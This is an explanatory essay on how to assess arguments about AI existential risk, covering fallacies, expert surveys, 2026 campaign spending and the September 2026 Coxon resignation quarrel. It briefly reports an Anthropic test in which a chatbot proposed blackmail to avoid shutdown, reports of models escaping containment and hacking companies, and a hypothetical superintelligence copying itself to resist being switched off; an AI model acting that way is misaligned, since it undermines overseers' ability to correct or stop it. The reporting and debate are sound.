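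People who rely on fake experts present an unqualified person or institution as a credible source. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who expressed doubts about futuristic predictions of AI's capabilities when he was in charge of global affairs at Meta. An opponent of regulation who cites Clegg as an authority on those capabilities is using a fake expert, and so is a campaigner who counts Prince Harry's signature on the superintelligence statement as scientific support. Either man may have a good argument, but his fame doesn't make it stronger.

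Logical fallacies are easy to find on both sides. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, repeats a remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributed to unnamed AI researchers: machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. The same reasoning would rule out anything happening for the first time. Yampolskiy also commits a fallacy when he argues that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence outweighs scepticism once we multiply it by "the infinite value of the Universe". Every probability above zero gives the same infinite result, so we cannot use the calculation to tell a serious danger from a silly one. The calculation could equally justify pursuing superintelligence, because Yampolskiy suggests elsewhere in the paper that a safe version could remove all the other threats to humanity's existence, and even a tiny chance of that would have the same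 infinite value.

An impossible expectation is a demand for an unrealistic degree of certainty before anyone acts. Yampolskiy makes such a demand when he requires developers to show that a system will be safe no matter how capable it is, how it is used or how long it runs. He concedes that nobody can meet this standard, and compares meeting it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe for everyone. By contrast, asking for tests in proportion to the danger would be ordinary engineering practice.

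*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes close to the same fault from the other direction. It argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable) or strategic misalignment (AI that schemes against its makers' intentions) should move a rational observer towards scepticism. An absence of warning signs does count as evidence, but its weight depends on whether the signs would have appeared by now if the danger were real:

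P(no warning signs yet, if catastrophe is coming) ÷ P(no warning signs yet, if it is not)

For most of those sixty years, AI systems were far too weak to show either behaviour, so the ratio should be fairly close to 1. If the ratio is 0.8, someone who began at 10 per cent should move to about 8 per cent.

The paper names observations that would count against its argument, as a sceptic should. TVW has since noted reports that frontier models broke out of containment and hacked real companies. A sceptic can reasonably dispute whether the reported behaviour was strategic misalignment. But someone who insisted on seeing a completed takeover before taking any precautions would be asking for evidence that could only arrive too late.

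Cherry-picking can misinform an audience even when every statement is true, as when a speaker quotes only LeCun's tiny estimate of the chance of doom, or only Yampolskiy's near-certainty of it.

A conspiracy theory proposes a secret plan, often to hide a truth. Some critics say that companies talk about extinction as marketing, while Yampolskiy likens the AI industry to the tobacco and oil companies that denied dangers they knew about. Such charges can be legitimate when there is evidence for them. Swoboda and colleagues describe a July 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. Investigators can check such a complaint. A charge becomes a conspiracy theory when its believers treat every denial and every missing document as further proof.

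Finding one of these techniques shows that an argument is bad, but its conclusion may still be true. West (2016), in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, objected that the idea of denialism is "inadequately testable". The objection has some force, because a determined reader can find a fallacy in almost any opponent's work. Zanartu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise twelve fallacies in climate misinformation. It classified 74 per cent of the test passages correctly and made no mistakes on fake experts. It did much worse on "slothful induction", or ignoring relevant evidence, scoring 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A reader has to know the evidence to notice that some of it is missing. Climate claims can be checked against settled findings, but there are none on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

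### Yampolskiy's "AI risk deniers"

Yampolskiy's paper tries to class people who doubt AI risk with people who deny climate change. He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", and he cites Wikipedia's article on climate change denial as the model for his terms. He sensibly distinguishes rejecting the risks of existing systems, which he calls "pure denialism", from doubt about future superintelligence, which he calls scepticism because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. He also calls the sceptics smart and ethical people.

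Other parts of the paper blur this distinction. Yampolskiy says that denial is often implicit, as when researchers accept the science but don't act on it. By that standard, anyone who takes the risk seriously but works on something else would be a denier. He also compares a sudden leap to superintelligence with global temperature rising 100 degrees in a week. The comparison conveys how bad such an event would be, but not how likely it is.

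The label only fits if there is a consensus to deny. Yampolskiy finds one in the AI safety community "and beyond it", and his evidence is open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centres. These show support for devoting resources to safety, which 72 per cent of Grace's respondents also favoured in late 2024. But Yampolskiy then describes sceptics as people who doubt the safety community's consensus on superintelligence, including how likely and how severe the danger is. The letters do not establish any such consensus among experts, and the surveys contradict it. About half of Grace's respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10 per cent.

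His choice of experts also largely determines the answer. He sets aside most AI researchers as "wrong experts", reasonably, because skill in building AI is not skill in judging its safety. But if only safety researchers count, they will largely agree that the danger is serious, since many chose the work because they already thought so. Agreement among climate scientists is much better evidence, because people study the atmosphere for many reasons.

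Yampolskiy also answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried. He says it misrepresents their views and would be irrelevant anyway, since 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. This is true, but it undermines his own accusation of denial, which depends on what the experts accept. He also writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who takes that literally will assume that every sceptic is badly read, and because no evidence could change that assumption, it is itself close to denial.

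### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of Unanimous AI, accused a different group of denial in his Big Think essay "The rise of AI denialism". According to Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, he argued that society has entered denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He objected to pundits who call AI's output "slop", describe the investment boom as a bubble and say rapid progress is over. He predicted that AI agents with generated faces will soon assist and influence people throughout the day, and warned that denial makes it harder to prepare for the risks.

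In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) replied on 13 January that the label is a way to dismiss critics without hearing them. She wrote that she and others who oppose AI products are not afraid or under-informed, but reject Rosenberg's premises that "AI" is a meaningful category, that its spread is inevitable and that it holds great promise. She pointed to artists, teachers, labour organisers and opponents of data centres as people already taking part in the debate on their own terms.

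Bender is right about the label, because Rosenberg was defending a forecast about how people will live, and a forecast is not an established fact that anyone can deny. Mind Matters adds that he named none of the people he accused. Its publisher, the Discovery Institute, is best known for promoting intelligent design over evolution, but readers can check this complaint themselves. Some of the statements Rosenberg attacked can also be tested. Someone who said in 2025 that progress had stopped, but changed their mind when better models appeared, was a sceptic, while someone who keeps saying it regardless of how models perform is closer to a denier.

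Ethan Mollick, a business professor, invited critics to devise the hardest tests they could for AI systems. Bender declined, saying that it is not her job to do the companies' testing for them. Nobody owes a company free labour, and no test could settle her objections to how companies treat workers and data. But where her case depends on what the systems can or cannot do, she still needs to say what result would change her mind.

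The two writers mainly disputed AI's abilities and worth, not the risk of extinction, and Bender rejects the "doomers" along with the "boosters". So the exchange is not an example of experts denying existential risk.

### What serious sceptics argue

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the arguments that critics of existential risk make most often in the media, restated three of them as premises and conclusions, and assessed each. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so their reasoning is worth examining as well as their verdicts.

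According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk, and because societies already have other reasons to reduce them, they need not spend much on studying an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that curbing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they do not think the conclusion follows. Researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The starting claim is also doubtful, because several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can reply that combining them carelessly is a human failing too, but if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone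 decide where to spend money. This criticism refutes the strong conclusion, but not the milder argument that misuse deserves more of the money than takeover does.

According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, refuse it control of weapons or the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch it off. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema magazine in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips.

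Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could copy itself elsewhere, hack into the systems it needs and prepare for an attempt to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build it is a better checkpoint, but only if people recognise the danger in time and all agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory paused.

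Much of this reply depends on the definition of superintelligence. Relying on that definition is fair against critics who grant, for the sake of argument, that such a system could exist. It does little to answer someone who expects AI to remain well short of that level, where an off switch may well work. The checkpoints argument is also less reassuring than its supporters suppose, because checkpoints can stop a disaster only if people use them, and the pause letter was an attempt to use one.

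Both arguments concern how to respond to the danger, and neither shows that catastrophe is unlikely. An objection from LeCun, included in Yampolskiy's survey, does address the likelihood. LeCun argues that evolution gave humans the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. Researchers who accept instrumental convergence expect these drives to emerge anyway. LeCun answers that engineers brilliant enough to build so effective a machine would have to be extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy responds that research on game theory and economics predicts such drives even if nobody programs them. LeCun's argument is scepticism rather than denial, because experiments on how capable systems behave could change a fair-minded person's mind on this question.

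### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most popular argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the talk a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies.

Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, a corporate focus on future risks, and a similar focus among legislators. They ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. As for legislators,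 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", although they admit some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Their evidence is weak in places. One governor's record cannot show how legislators behave in general, and a lack of proof that the talk has distracted people does not prove that it hasn't.

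Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants either to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

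The table gives the changes among people who read about existential risks. The adjusted p-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
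| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In the second study, people rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. This drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The results are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and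 Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

Rating scales also let participants score every risk higher, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A critic who claims that attention to extinction has crowded out work on bias needs evidence about budgets or legislative time, but citing Hoes and Gilardi to refute that critic applies their result to a question they did not study.

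Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, makes an easier claim to defend. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes her as saying in November 2025 that nobody needs a deadly AI in ten years to know that AI does grave harm today, including through surveillance and disinformation. If those harms are real, they justify action whatever the chance of extinction.

### How to check for selective evidence

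A true figure can mislead in a few common ways, which take only minutes to check for. The first things to check are how many people answered the exact question behind the figure and then what the percentage measures. A median of 5 per cent means that the researcher in the middle gives disaster a 5 per cent chance. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out, it does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster.

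Next, a checker should read the full wording of the question and compare it with the claim. The checker should then find out whom the pollsters approached and when the answers were given, since they may be years older than the article quoting them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to Grace's survey because she doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract more junior people. Finally, the checker should look for results from the same source that the speaker left out, and ask whether they would change the conclusion.

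In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll that fails the test of wording. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March that year the main American association for AI research asked 193 of its fellows a single question, which was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied, a respectable 41 per cent. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. MIT Technology Review headlined Etzioni's article "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although the poll had not asked whether it was a threat.

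The poll contained no question about a threat. Etzioni inferred that experts saw none by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no danger. They noted that the same data could have produced the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni had also passed over a survey, cited by Bostrom, that did ask about harm. More than half of its respondents, all among the 100 most cited AI researchers, gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

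Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but the same checks expose gaps in their reply. They do not say how many of the 100 researchers responded, and their 15 per cent figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. The magazine introduced Dafoe as a Yale professor, but he was also a research associate at FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his reading of the poll.

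Campaigners made the opposite mistake with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from the survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The team contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some partial. Only 162 people answered the question behind the claim, and 81 of them gave 10 per cent or more. With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true share among people willing to respond could be anywhere from about 42 to 58 per cent.

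A critic could divide 81 by 4,271 and claim that fewer than 2 per cent of researchers are worried. That would be just as misleading, because it counts everyone who didn't answer the question as having said no. The number is small partly because people received different versions of the survey.

The choice of version matters more. The 162 answers came from the version about human inability to control AI, which had a median of 10 per cent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of only 5 per cent for the version about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. At least half of those respondents gave 5 per cent or less, so an opponent could have drawn a reassuring headline from the same survey. The gap may be chance, like the similar one in 2023. On an older question about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, Grace (2022) reported that 48 per cent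 gave at least 10 per cent and another 25 per cent gave zero, though people who repeated the claim rarely mentioned the zeros.

The claim has better support now than when it spread. In a late 2024 survey, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or disempowerment. Anyone making the claim should cite that survey, say "half of those who answered", and mention that the question covered both outcomes.

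Aaron Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all" if its development continues. He named the survey's organisers, used a current figure and did not claim to speak for every researcher, but he left out that the figure covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who answered 10 per cent therefore put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent at most, and at 5 per cent if they thought the two outcomes equally likely and mutually exclusive.

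Scher's error is smaller than Etzioni's, because Scher overstated the answer to a relevant question, whereas Etzioni's poll did not include the question in his headline. Scher's error is also easy to correct, since he could have reported the still alarming finding that the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power.

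## Examining campaigns and charges about motives

A campaign can quote surveys accurately and still mislead people who do not know who is behind it or what its backers want. An outsider can ask who pays for it, who speaks for it, whether the speakers disclose the payment, what policy they want, and which factual claims the message relies on. Knowing about the money and aims helps an outsider decide how far to trust the speakers, but only the factual claims bear on whether the speakers are right.

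### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily on the American congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation. Its main donors, which Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) lists from federal records, include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the rival network, Public First, which wants stricter rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also donated to it personally. The totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make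 Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm ($50 million); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million, to the non-profit arm); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Policy sought | One national framework that overrides state laws, with few restrictions | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them |
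| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but each network also has a non-profit arm that does not have to. Leading the Future's is called Build American AI, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that it can run "issue ads" without saying who paid. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors either, according to a news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic announced its own gift and stipulated that it could not be spent on elections, but a donation that covers public education frees other donors' money for campaigning. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet disclosed where Public First's super PACs got the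 $3.48 million they had spent. Criticism of hidden money should therefore apply to both sides.

The two networks agree on more than their advertising suggests. Both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and they differ most over whether a federal law should override state laws. Donors on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in companies that would have to comply with state laws. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic says it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents gave so much. Its rivals suspect that it favours rules that would be easier for it to meet than for them.

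The advertisements made few checkable claims about AI. Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only to technology investment that would "defeat China". It contained no claim about AI risk for a researcher to correct. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation.

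The clearest attempt to send a message was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on powerful AI models. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, even though it had spent less. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

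The fight also cost Leading the Future part of its expected funding. The group had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but the second half never came. In a Slack message in June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how the group had distracted people at the company. The New York Times reported the message on 30 September. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, adds that OpenAI had stated publicly ten days before the message that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the staff with the reversal. Brockman gave the distraction as his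 reason and did not say in the message that he had changed his mind about regulation, so a campaigner cannot fairly cite it as evidence that he had.

Two figures for the Brockmans are easy to confuse because both are $50 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the couple put $50 million mainly into Republican campaigns, which is a total for their political giving. The couple had also once promised $50 million to Leading the Future, which received $25 million.

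Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its 41 winners out of 48 in November are not strong evidence of great influence. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. If 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, and the other eight had an even chance, Leading the Future could expect 42 winners without changing any votes. It did take a risk in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million (more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit) on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points. According to Stan, the group had just over $20 million left afterwards.

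Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry did badly, but Democrats won across the country, and many voters were angry about data centres, which raise electricity bills. Two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The question did not mention extinction, and HR NEWS notes that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Campaign money also did not reliably buy candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed the state rules that its funders oppose.

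### Paid videos and chosen witnesses

Campaigners who warn about AI also pay to reach the public. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the source of these figures, also reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

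A video's view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed it. The audience also came for the creator, who may disagree with the sponsor. Hank Green, the presenter behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers therefore need to know that a video is sponsored and by whom, since "sponsored by a non-profit" would not tell them that the non-profit wants strict limits on AI.

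Competition for viewers makes some of the claims in these videos less accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A person who sees only the title cannot tell that any murder took place in a test scenario, or how the researchers set it up.

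The Inquirer's article makes an unsupported claim of its own when it states, without citing a survey, that "most AI experts in academia and industry" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The sentence may be true, because "imminent" is a strong word and Grace did not ask about imminent danger in her survey. But readers could easily take it to mean that most experts dismiss the danger, which her results contradict.

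Palisade Research took a different approach and published interviews in which laboratory staff speak for themselves. It admits that the sample is unrepresentative, as the section on surveys described. SMARTmania gives further reasons for caution. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them, and the people who agreed to take part were mostly those with something to say. The only interviewee who had worked at Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade. His opinion deserves a hearing, but he isn't an independent witness. Palisade also states that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted much of the interest in such interviews.

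The interviewees were open about their positions. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. That explains why someone worried about the risks might stay, though people in any job have a motive to believe their work does good.

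### The claim that SB 1047 would jail developers

The 2024 fight over SB 1047 shows how a campaign can rely largely on a single factual claim. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, proposed the bill, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow plans to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In June, the start-up investor Y Combinator published a letter against the bill, signed by many start-up founders, which claimed that developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their software.

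The text at that time did include a criminal penalty, because developers had to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the law. Under Californian law, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false. A developer could therefore have gone to prison for lying to the agency, but not, as Y Combinator had suggested, for honestly misjudging what a model might do.

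In July, Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in a public letter that rejected the claim about prison as false and explained what perjury requires. In August, legislators removed the perjury clause and the new agency from the bill, leaving only civil penalties, which the state's attorney general would have had to seek in court. From then on, the claim had no basis in the text. In September, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, still listed it among misrepresentations of the bill.

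Changing the text was probably a better answer than the letter, because critics could no longer cite any clause that threatened prison. Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it covered the largest models whether or not anybody used them in risky settings. He did not rely on the claim about prison in his veto message, so we cannot tell whether the claim affected the outcome or only helped to recruit opponents.

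Supporters of the bill exaggerated in the other direction when they called it light-touch and said that it only required companies to do what they had already promised. Several leading companies had promised to test their models for severe risks, but the bill added yearly outside audits and fines tied to the cost of training a model. A small firm that hoped to build a large model one day had reason to care about both. The bill's defeat did not hurt Wiener politically. In November 2026 he won a seat in Congress with help from Public First.

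### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. He also wrote that many executives softened their language in public but expressed fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread.

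Coxon made a claim about what other people believe and supported it with private conversations that outsiders cannot check. His word "could" also leaves the probability open. His evidence would be stronger if he had said how many colleagues he meant and how likely they thought the outcome was. He later conceded he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

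Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He also said that present models posed little risk, and that he worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI improves itself. News summaries often left out these qualifications. The key facts listed at the top of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed the 10 per cent to Anthropic, although the article itself correctly gave it as Hubinger's own estimate.

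Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field, including Hinton, backed the warning. Hinton's support added little evidence, because he had published his own estimate long before. The safety researcher Paul Christiano's contribution deserves more attention. He said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He already took the danger seriously, so his changed estimate suggests that something in the evidence had moved him, though an outsider would still need to know what it was.

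On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who heads a rival company, echoed him. Geoffrey Irving, one of Palisade's interviewees, thought the proposal was too weak. He said that the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement, and that any of them could stop on its own.

Trump answered on 14 September with six posts on his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said that the fear of AI destroying the world was a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". Gulf News reports that he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and asked why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was being interviewed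 on stage in Los Angeles. He told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

Huang had dismissed such warnings well before that call. At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang's company sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models and would lose business if AI development slowed. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, as it is for Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

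A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump's charge was that the people issuing the warnings don't believe them. Private messages in which they mocked their own warnings would support the charge, but Trump produced no such evidence. Grace's survey of late 2024 is evidence against it. Her respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, and they had no obvious reason to lie, since they answered anonymously and gained neither customers nor publicity. They could still be mistaken.

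The comparison with climate change fails too, because doubting Hubinger's 10 per cent is not denial in the way that calling global warming a scam is. Trump could have made a reasonable sceptical case by asking where that number came from. Instead he attacked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities", although Coxon had written about systems that can hack anything and acquire money and power.

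Trump's adviser David Sacks offered a more developed version of the charge. He described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) timed for the elections. Part of this is true. Rich donors fund the movement, and ControlAI's accounts of its own work confirm that the movement pays for videos. But donors can pay people to say what they already think. To show that Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated operation, Sacks would need evidence that somebody coordinated it. Sacks also has a stake, since he recently started his own AI super PAC.

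The BBC then interviewed current and former staff of companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some of whom reacted to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to a summary by Mesazhi, an Albanian news site. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real proof that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, pointed out that people had discussed the idea for many years and had not suddenly come to believe it. He was concerned about more concrete dangers, such as users getting round a model's safety restrictions.

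These interviews disprove Coxon's statement if it means that everyone building AI shares his fear, but they don't show that few do. The BBC and Palisade each chose their own speakers, so neither set of interviews can be used to measure how opinion divides inside the laboratories. Fraser's remark also sets a demanding standard with the word "inevitably", because Hubinger's estimate leaves a chance of up to 90 per cent that people survive the decade.

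### Are the warnings marketing?

Before September, critics had already accused the companies of profiting from fear. In April, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the European research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by demanding more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to hypothetical future dangers, so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small by comparison and only the executives seem able to control their creations.

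Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium but did not stop their own work. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned all this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story was effective and used it.

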